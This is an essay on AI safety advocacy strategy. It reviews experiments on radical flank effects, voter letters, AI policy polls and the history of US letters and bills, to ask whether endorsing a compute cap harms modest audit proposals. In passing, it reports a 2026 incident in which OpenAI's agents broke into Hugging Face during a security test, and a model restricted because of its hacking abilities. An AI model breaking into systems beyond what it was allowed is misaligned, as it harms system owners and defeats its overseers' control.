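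Researchers at the University at Buffalo concluded that the door-in-the-face technique makes people more likely to say yes but has no statistically significant effect on whether they do what they promised, according to Medical Xpress' *Famous 'door-in-the-face' persuasion strategy results in verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (2012). This matters to any campaign that counts lawmakers' signatures, since a signature is much easier to get than a vote.

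### Radical demands and radical tactics

Someone who endorses a compute cap makes a radical demand by ordinary means, such as testimony or an article. Most experiments on the radical flank effect test radical tactics instead. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. In two later experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, descriptions of blockades and spray paint put people off the activists. One of the researchers told Anthropocene Magazine that they found no evidence that support for the wider climate movement fell (*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). These results are little evidence of how people would react to a scientist who calmly tells a committee that training runs need a legal limit.

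Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied a campaign group's demands and tactics independently. Their first experiment, with 1,116 American participants, concerned animal rights. Each participant read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, concerned the climate movement. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over fifteen years.

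The table gives the average support for the moderate group, depending on what participants had read about the other group.

| The other group's demand and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

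Radical tactics by the other group raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, because participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. A radical demand had no significant effect on support in either experiment. The researchers suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements, which groups write to present themselves well.

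The first two rows are the most relevant to the AI dispute, because the other group stays peaceful in both and only its demand changes. Support for the moderates was slightly higher after the radical demand, by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment and by 1.8 points on the 100-point scale in the climate experiment. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size, gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.1 to 0.5 points for animal rights and −2 to 5.5 points for climate. A large backlash against the moderates is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small backlash or a small benefit is possible.

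The group that made the radical demand did much worse. In the animal rights experiment, support for it averaged 2.53 with the radical demand and 4.46 with the moderate one, a loss about twice as large as that from radical tactics. A pragmatist who adds a compute cap to an existing request for audits is both the radical group and the moderate group, a case Simpson and his co-authors did not test. Their results are more reassuring for a group that wants audits and has an ally calling for a cap than for one that is considering calling for a cap itself.

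Even the reassuring findings depend on people telling the moderate and radical groups apart. Participants read descriptions of two named groups, one straight after the other, which the researchers say encourages a contrast between them. With more time between the descriptions, people might treat the groups as one. There were hints of this in the climate experiment, where radical tactics also had a negative effect on support for the moderates, though larger positive effects outweighed it. Opponents could strengthen that negative effect by persuading the public that the two groups are really one, and nobody in these experiments had a reason to do so. Trevor Levin worries that busy officials already lump AI safety groups together.

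Social Change Lab (2022), a research group that studies protest movements, looked for the same effect during a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people for the group just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth.

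The study didn't randomly assign people to hear about the blockade. The UN climate conference COP27 began the day before the protests and was in the news throughout, so someone who started paying attention to climate news that week might have learned more about both organisations. The researchers answer that the conference should then have produced a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, and they found none. That is a fair reply, but people who noticed the protests may still have differed in other ways from people who didn't.

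Growing awareness of the radicals went with more support for a moderate organisation, Friends of the Earth, but with slightly less support for climate policies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Support for the policies seemed to fall among people who already disliked Friends of the Earth and rise among people who liked it. This pattern was clear when comparing people's overall awareness of the radicals, but not when looking at changes in awareness during the campaign. The result matters for AI policy because pragmatists want an audit law to pass, and a better public image for the groups lobbying for audits would do little to make up for lost votes on the law.

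### Letters from legislators

Elected politicians also worry that voters will punish them personally for endorsing something unpopular. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested whether voters do this with eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest who let the researchers randomise their official letters. For each legislator, they looked for the positions with the least public support in the district. They surveyed voters, sent letters only about positions the recipient did not already share, and surveyed the same people again about a week later in what was presented as an unrelated poll.

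In the first study, in 2013, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 voters and sent the rest nothing. The researchers reached 395 of the 1,146 again. Those who had received a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue. Voters who had disagreed with him beforehand approved of him more if they had received a letter, but this higher approval might only mean that people like getting letters.

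The second study, in 2014, dealt with that problem by sending everyone a letter. It covered seven legislators, more than a thousand voters and 17 issues, including a higher minimum wage, school vouchers and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. A control letter described the legislator's services and local achievements. A second version also stated the legislator's position on an issue, with almost no justification, and a third added several paragraphs of argument. The brief statement reduced disagreement with the position by about 7 points. The long argument had a smaller effect, which might have been due to chance. Voters who received a position they opposed rated the legislator no lower than voters who received the control letter.

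Some voters adopted the position, and the researchers detected no loss of approval for the legislators. They calculate that any average loss was probably no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that politicians overestimate the danger of disagreeing with voters. The legislators were surprised by how much they had influenced opinion. Broockman and Butler suggest that politicians mostly hear from unusually engaged constituents, whose views are firmer than average.

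The evidence is weaker than the figure of 0.03 suggests, however, because many voters never learned the position. The letters raised the share who could correctly name it by only 11 to 14 points. If the whole effect on approval came from those extra voters, an average loss of 0.03 could mean that their approval fell by about a quarter of the scale. That calculation is pessimistic, since some people who would have guessed correctly anyway also read the letter. But an opponent's campaign would make the position known to far more voters.

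No opponent sent a competing letter, which the researchers think might have changed the results. They also expect different results on moral issues and on issues that voters find especially important. Few voters knew much about these legislators. In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler said he expected a president or a member of Congress to have larger effects on opinion. But prominent politicians also attract better-funded opponents.

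The studies suggest that a state legislator who favours a compute cap would do little harm by saying so in one clear sentence in a letter to voters, and might win a few of them over. They do not show how this would affect the legislator's audit bill, because Broockman and Butler did not survey the other legislators who would vote on it.

### Experiments on AI messages

A brief search found no experiment in which people first hear someone endorse a compute cap, a ban or a treaty and then judge a modest AI rule. Such a study may exist, but the most relevant AI research from 2025 and 2026 addresses related questions.

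The largest of these experiments is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random (a conjoint design). Each proposal put either innovation or public safety first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or through international collaboration. Randomizing the features let the researchers estimate how much changing one of them raises or lowers support for a proposal.

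Participants chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The preferences for government over company control, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as large. Participants also rated each proposal separately on a scale from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint.

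These averages are mildly encouraging for supporters of an IAEA-style agency, since making a rule international did not lower average support. But the two countries whose agreement matters most were exceptions. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese participants preferred national ones. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI, so an agency presented mainly as arms control might do better than one for AI in general. Support for "international collaboration" also doesn't imply support for foreign inspectors in an American data centre, which would be much harder to accept.

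Study participants with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also put safety ahead of innovation, but less strongly than other participants. They were more willing than others to give authority to government. If legislators resemble this group, advocates who rely on the average voter's preference for safety will overestimate how favorably legislators will respond. This is only weak evidence, though, because legislators are a small and unusual part of the group.

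A conjoint experiment measures how adding a stronger feature to a proposal changes support for it, whereas the pragmatists worry that an unchanged modest proposal will lose support when its sponsor endorses something stronger elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg's design could be adapted to address this, for example by adding a compute cap as a possible feature and checking whether an audit proposal becomes more popular when the rival proposal includes a cap. Even then, neither proposal would have an identified sponsor, so the experiment would miss any damage to a sponsor's reputation.

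In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters' support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when they could choose a more modest measure, mandatory standards, instead. The poll questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the drop is too large to be chance. The different wording explains part of the drop, since someone who has to pick one option may choose standards and still be content with a ban.

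This result is awkward for both camps. Mandatory standards beat every alternative in the poll, including a ban, so mentioning a ban did not frighten voters away from standards. That counts a little against the backlash argument. But offering standards also cut support for the ban by a third, which is what members of the ambitious camp fear will happen when pragmatists offer legislators an easier choice. The poll presented its options neutrally, however, and voters might react differently if the group asking for standards had also campaigned for the ban. The ban, on data centres near people's homes, is also partly about noise, water and electricity bills.

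Tests of extinction warnings are closer to what advocates say. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that tested a script about AI. The script was meant to start with people's current concerns about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and end with the need for regulation. The first version cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, in support of the warning, but participants treated the danger as conjecture.

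Between the rounds, details emerged of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. The firm replaced the three names with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The researchers thought the change had a sizable persuasive effect, and that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

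Focus groups are small, participants influence one another, and nobody assigned people at random to the two scripts. News coverage had changed too, although most participants had missed it. So the size of the effect is unknown, but its direction is believable. In these groups, a concrete event persuaded people more than statements by three prominent men did, perhaps because all three sell AI. That is some evidence against the ambitious camp's hope that such statements will make strong measures respectable. The result fits the hope behind conditional endorsement that evidence of danger will change minds, and an advocate who had named that evidence in advance could now point to it.

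Both scripts ended with regulation in general, so in Levin's terms they tested warnings more than requests. The focus groups support using vivid warnings, but they do not show whether the audience would have stayed sympathetic if the scripts had requested a compute cap.

Other large experiments on AI and public opinion have mostly studied different questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), for instance, ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI's effects on jobs and the economy have not become a polarising political issue. Researchers can therefore recruit enough people for a direct test.

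### Lawmakers, opponents and time

All of these experiments measure how ordinary people respond, but the dispute is largely about how officials would respond. A legislative aide reads many proposals, knows some of the advocates personally and has to consider what the committee chair will think. The aide might notice a radical endorsement that the public would miss, or might care about it less, having met many people who hold ambitious ideas and also offer useful amendments. Experiments on students and voters can't show which is more likely.

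The experiments also leave out attacks by organised opponents, which are what pragmatists fear most. In a real campaign, an AI company or trade group would decide whether an endorsement was worth attacking and spend money to publicise it. That could make a harmless statement damaging, but it could also waste the money by advertising an idea that many voters like.

Simpson and his co-authors measured reactions within a single sitting, Broockman and Butler after about a week, and Social Change Lab within about two weeks. But a ratchet takes years, as does the gradual widening of the Overton window that the ambitious camp hopes for. An endorsement that hurts an audit bill this spring could still help a treaty in 2030, and one that does no damage this spring could make its author look foolish by then.

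The designs also don't test the ambitious camp's most interesting argument, Joe Collman's hope that experts can create common knowledge by speaking publicly. Messages sent to individuals at random change what each person believes, but not what they think everyone else has heard. If support for a cap depends on people seeing one another endorse it, as in the example of the ten legislators, such an experiment will find almost no effect even when a public declaration would have a large one.

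### A direct test

A better experiment would keep an audit bill exactly the same and vary only what its sponsor has said about a compute cap. Each participant would read one of these versions:

| Version | What participants learn before they judge the audit bill |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing about a cap |
| Dismissal | The sponsor has called a cap infeasible |
| Conditional endorsement | The sponsor would support a cap if the other leading AI states accepted the same limit |
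| Full endorsement | The sponsor wants a cap now |
| Outside group | The sponsor has not mentioned a cap, but a separate group is campaigning for one |

Half of each group would then see an opponent's advertisement against the bill, which would quote the statement about the cap if there was one. Participants would say whether they supported the audit bill, whether they supported a cap and how much they trusted the sponsor. To measure behaviour as well as stated opinions, the researchers could offer them the chance to message their representative. A second survey some months later would show whether any effect had lasted.

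The comparisons would address most of the dispute. If full endorsement lowered support for the bill but an outside group's campaign did not, a division of labour would make sense. If silence and dismissal gave the same result, advocates would gain nothing by calling a cap impossible. If conditional endorsement did well only until the advertisement appeared, the conditions would not protect a politician in an election.

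The experiment would have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of the two groups who support the audit bill. With the number 7.84, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance. To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, they would need about 1,560 people per group. Testing five versions, each with and without the advertisement, would take about 15,600 people, slightly more than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. To detect a fall of only 2 points, they would need about 9,800 people per group.

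Legislators are harder to study because there are so few of them, only about 7,400 at the state level in the United States. If a tenth of them answered, and researchers compared only silence with full endorsement, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 percentage points. There are more legislative staff, and they often read the bills more closely, so they would probably be the better sample.

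Advocacy groups could also randomise their own briefings. A group that favours a cap could say so to some offices and discuss only audits with the others, then compare how many of each sponsor the audit bill. Every statement would be honest, though the ambitious camp would object to leaving the cap out of some briefings. Staff in neighbouring offices talk, so randomising by state or committee would work better than randomising by office. If ControlAI had split the 150 or so British lawmakers it briefed evenly between two versions, it could have detected only a difference of more than 20 percentage points. Several groups would therefore have to pool their briefings and agree beforehand to publish the result.

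## Surveys of the public and of policymakers

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they want to stop or slow AI development. The answers bear on whether a compute cap is politically feasible, since a legislator who expects voters to hate the idea has a good reason not to raise it. They don't measure the effects of endorsing a cap.

### A ban, a pause or guardrails

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68% of likely voters supported the bill, as did 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

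Three months earlier, the AI Policy Institute had asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research had proved them safe. By wide margins, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation and "regulatory guardrails" to the ban. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

Two other autumn polls offered milder choices. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos ran one, which The Straits Times reports in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll ran the other, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an Arabic report from Elbalad News gives its figures on pausing.

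| Pollster and date (2026) | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
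| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Americans nationwide | Pause until someone can assess safety, slow down for the same purpose, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |

Support for some kind of stop therefore ranges from 21% to 68%. News events might explain a little of that range, but the AI Policy Institute asked the same people both of its questions on the same days, and support for an identically described ban was 42 points lower with one alternative than with the other.

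Many people accept a ban without preferring it. If Congress held a yes-or-no vote on the Sanders bill, the 68% would be the more relevant number. But opponents would offer a milder alternative, and the 21% is a better guide to what would happen then.

The guardrails option was unusually attractive, though, because it described safety measures that would prevent AI from helping anyone make bioweapons and from evading human control. Voters who believe companies can deliver this have little reason to want a ban, but the ambitious camp mostly doubts that companies can. Audits and incident reports promise much less, so a poll that offered them as the alternative to the ban might find more support for the ban.

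Polls that didn't force a choice between two policies also suggest that most people want AI to go slower but not to stop. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted AI stopped completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, nearly three times as many as wanted a pause. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people could support standards without giving anything else up.

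Opinion was much the same in 2023. That August, 72% of 1,001 voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes a September poll of 1,118 people in which 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. YouGov ran both polls for the AI Policy Institute. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right.

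These questions differ too much to show a trend. Still, majorities have favored caution for at least three years, and Congress has not passed a strong measure. Either these majorities have little political influence or politicians don't know about them, and there is some evidence for each.

### Treaties and an international agency

In July and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults, who read a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before they answered. Experts from each side checked the text. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. For a modest measure, government tests for AI programs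 that make decisions about people's health care, jobs or loans, support was 79%.

Support for a strong international measure was therefore within five points of support for a modest domestic one, although most respondents also found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Support for the treaty had fallen from 81% in 2024, and killer robots are easier to oppose than large training runs. The group's 2024 survey, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that voters favoured an international body to regulate large-scale AI projects, which is closer to an IAEA-style agency.

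In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55% to 26%. The question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and included the objection that China might continue without restrictions. Republicans supported the idea by a smaller margin, 49% to 33%.

Three months later, YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between working with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as quickly as possible. According to Yu's report for the China Review News Agency, 85% chose cooperation. The wording probably explains most of the gap between this poll and the AI Policy Institute's, since Americans are unlikely to prefer cooperating with China to cooperating with other countries in general. YouGov's alternative to cooperation sounded reckless, while the AI Policy Institute's question included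 a reason to say no.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults. Respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important but preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to govern the technology. None of these polls asked about a limit on training compute, so direct evidence on public support for a cap is still missing.

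### How much a majority is worth

Legislators can safely ignore a majority that cares more about other issues. In mid-2026 a think-tank director who briefs policymakers wrote that about 1% of respondents named AI when Gallup asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, though AI's prominence was rising fast. People also worry less about extinction than about some other dangers of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of respondents to an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of secure computer systems being hacked and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost.

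Voters' priorities can change quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, one participant recalled that until Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was overturned, surveys had not shown how badly its end would hurt Republicans. Another feared that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. AI's low ranking today is therefore good evidence about the next vote in Congress, but much weaker evidence about one held after a disaster.

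People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, regardless of their content. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Taken literally, that statement is close to the ban that only 21% chose over guardrails. Disagreeing with it would have seemed like wanting uncontrolled superintelligence, so the 82% is weak evidence of how people would react to a bill.

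Ipsos's own polls may show the same bias. In March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). In September, Ipsos asked instead whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and 55% chose good, while about a third were unsure or didn't answer. One would expect support to have risen by then, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

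Survey questions about AI safety often leave out trade-offs, but a Politico poll in September 2026 included one. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Some people may take the risk less seriously than their answer suggests, or they may think China would build the dangerous system anyway.

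Competition with China doesn't defeat every proposal. The Straits Times reports that 73% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll put safe and responsible development above staying ahead of the world, while 23% chose the reverse. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. But someone can prefer safety in the abstract and still hope to keep the lead, whereas Politico asked people to accept losing it. Opponents of a compute cap would certainly frame the choice as Politico did. A speaker who endorses a cap only if China accepts the same limit can answer them better than one who asks America to stop alone.

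Voters who agree that AI should be regulated can also disagree about who should do it. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in October 2026 found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). In a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose among several overseers, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

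Finally, many poll sponsors want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* states that Daniel Colson founded the institute to advocate oversight of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for cooperation against nuclear and biological dangers, co-sponsored the poll about working with China.

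The news organisations and Quinnipiac had no such campaign to promote, and they also found large majorities for caution, so those majorities aren't just a product of sponsorship. But of the 2026 polls described here, only those by Data for Progress and the AI Policy Institute found a majority for an actual pause or ban. Sponsorship can't fully explain majorities for a pause either, because in 2023 YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some AI development, depending on the framing.

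### What politicians think voters want

Even firm public support won't help a measure if politicians are unaware of that support. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared the politicians' guesses about their constituents' opinions on nine issues with estimates of the constituents' actual opinions. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more. One likely cause is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more, especially Republican legislators.

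Congressional staff make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed about a hundred senior aides and found that they systematically misjudged what constituents wanted. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudged constituents more. Aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views.

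Ordinary citizens also misjudge one another's views. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans about major climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported them, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did.

Nobody seems to have measured such errors for AI. They could be smaller or run the other way, since AI doesn't divide the parties as guns and climate do. Still, politicians hear about AI disproportionately from companies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry took part in 84, civil society groups in 12 and academics in one.

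Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of voters in every district want a ban on superintelligence, and each legislator would sponsor one if at least half of their district wanted it. If the legislators all guess that only 40% do, none of them introduces a bill. Journalists then have no bill to report on, voters conclude that few others share their opinion, and each legislator takes the others' inaction as confirmation. An adviser who called the ban infeasible would be describing the legislature correctly but misjudging public opinion.

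An endorsement could break this pattern. If one legislator backs a ban and keeps their seat, colleagues learn something about voters that they couldn't learn from a poll. Better data alone may not be enough. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at a dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and their perceptions of those opinions became no more accurate. Endorsements might work where data didn't, but Kalla and Porter didn't test them.

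The argument also depends on the politicians being wrong. An aide's guess that 30% of voters want a pause is 38 points below the Data for Progress result but matches Quinnipiac's. If the aide is estimating how many people would still want the pause after a hostile campaign, the low guess may be sensible. Open endorsement would then reveal how easily opponents could reduce support.

### What policymakers themselves believe

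Surveys of policymakers about AI are rare. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023. A majority favoured government oversight of AI, and Republican support reached a majority in the second year. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These answers are old for this subject, and local officials will not negotiate a treaty. There seems to be no comparable survey of national legislators on compute caps or bans.

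Policymakers' public statements are a poor substitute for surveys of their views. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. But discussing a danger is much easier than backing a remedy. When the news site Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates that August about Sanders's call to pause AI, many avoided answering (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres but declined to comment on halting the technology. Her office may have opposed a halt, been unsure, or thought that data centres were the better issue.

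Advocates have tried to fill the gap by questioning policymakers informally. One, who doubted in a reply to Trevor Levin that radical ideas cost groups their credibility, had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety community what annoyed them in meetings or wasted their time. None said that people's ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that couldn't understand why something wasn't possible.

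This is a useful hint, because a common reaction would probably have come up at least once. But even in a random sample, if none of 20 people mentioned it, up to about 14% of policymakers could plausibly still hold that view, or about 7% if none of 40 did. The sample was also far from random, because officials who find AI safety groups too radical can decline the meeting. Those who accept may be too polite to tell a visiting advocate, and the advocate gave only a rough count from memory. Above all, "What annoys you?" is the wrong question for this dispute, because an aide could find a conversation about compute caps fascinating and afterwards trust the visitor's advice on audits a little less.

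The think-tank director's 2026 account draws on two years of briefing policymakers, mainly in Europe and at international institutions. The director thought that most of the people who run AI summits or work at bodies such as the UN had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. The director also reported that after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, ministers' advisers listened to warnings about cyberattacks but still asked whether it was all hype.

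The director also described advocates censoring themselves. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, wrote a joint submission that named no specific danger because they feared officials would stop reading. The director's own group removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, and the director later regretted this. Of 1,534 submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, fewer than 1% discussed extinction or similar outcomes, though about 7% raised some form of losing control.

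If this picture is accurate, many officials haven't rejected strong measures, which helps the ambitious camp's case. But the director runs an organisation that does this kind of briefing, was asking funders to support more of it, and admitted the conflict of interest. The account has no interview records or comparison group, and people in meetings rarely say whether they have dismissed an idea or never considered it. The count of submissions is firmer evidence, but an omission could reflect disbelief as easily as caution.

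The account also contains evidence for the pragmatists. The director conceded that advocates can lose their place in technical and diplomatic meetings, and felt that risk personally. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, reported after an AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles treated talk of very powerful AI as impolite and slightly discrediting. Yet Ball, who had brought a report, also changed some minds there.

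## What followed open endorsements in the United States

Since 2023, several groups of well-known people in the United States have asked the government to stop AI development. What followed is the most direct evidence of the effects of such requests, which surveys and experiments can't show. However, other events during the same period make those effects hard to isolate.

### The letters of 2023

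In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than a thousand scientists and industry leaders signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No company paused, Congress did not take up a moratorium, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

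In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised the extinction statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and contained no specific policy proposal. In July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In October, President Biden signed the executive order whose reporting rules Trevor Levin praised.

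The strong request therefore did not stop modest measures from arriving within seven months. It is much less clear whether the request helped them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter and GPT-4 eight days before it, so the White House would probably have turned to AI anyway.

Clearer evidence of the letter's influence came three years later, in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Congress, 2026). In his office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the sponsors quoted the 2023 letter and three company heads. Musk had said he would slow AI down if he could. Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei had said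 he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down.

Sanders's office kept the conditions when it repeated these statements, but it used the statements to support a construction ban that did not wait for other countries. Someone who endorses a conditional pause should expect allies as well as opponents to use the endorsement for their own purposes.

### SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

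California's SB 1047 is the ambitious camp's favourite example of a modest bill that opponents treated as extreme. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and remain able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe.

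Opponents warned that the bill would drive AI companies out of California and could put developers in prison. In August Wiener removed a proposed new agency and the criminal penalties, which concerned false statements to the state. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

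The concessions won over one important company but not the rest of the opposition, so the ambitious camp is right that a modest text gave little protection. But SB 1047 is an imperfect test of how a bill fares when its backers have never alarmed anyone. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors, and opponents pointed to that link when they dismissed the bill as the work of "doomers". The Center had published a warning about extinction, though, and if such a warning is enough to discredit a bill, pragmatists would have to hide their reasons for wanting audits as well as their views on a compute cap.

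A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it has no audit or shutdown requirement. This supports the view of Nate Soares's friend that a milder bill might have passed. Soares and Yudkowsky's book calling for a worldwide halt came out the same month Newsom signed the bill and evidently did not dissuade him.

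### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden.

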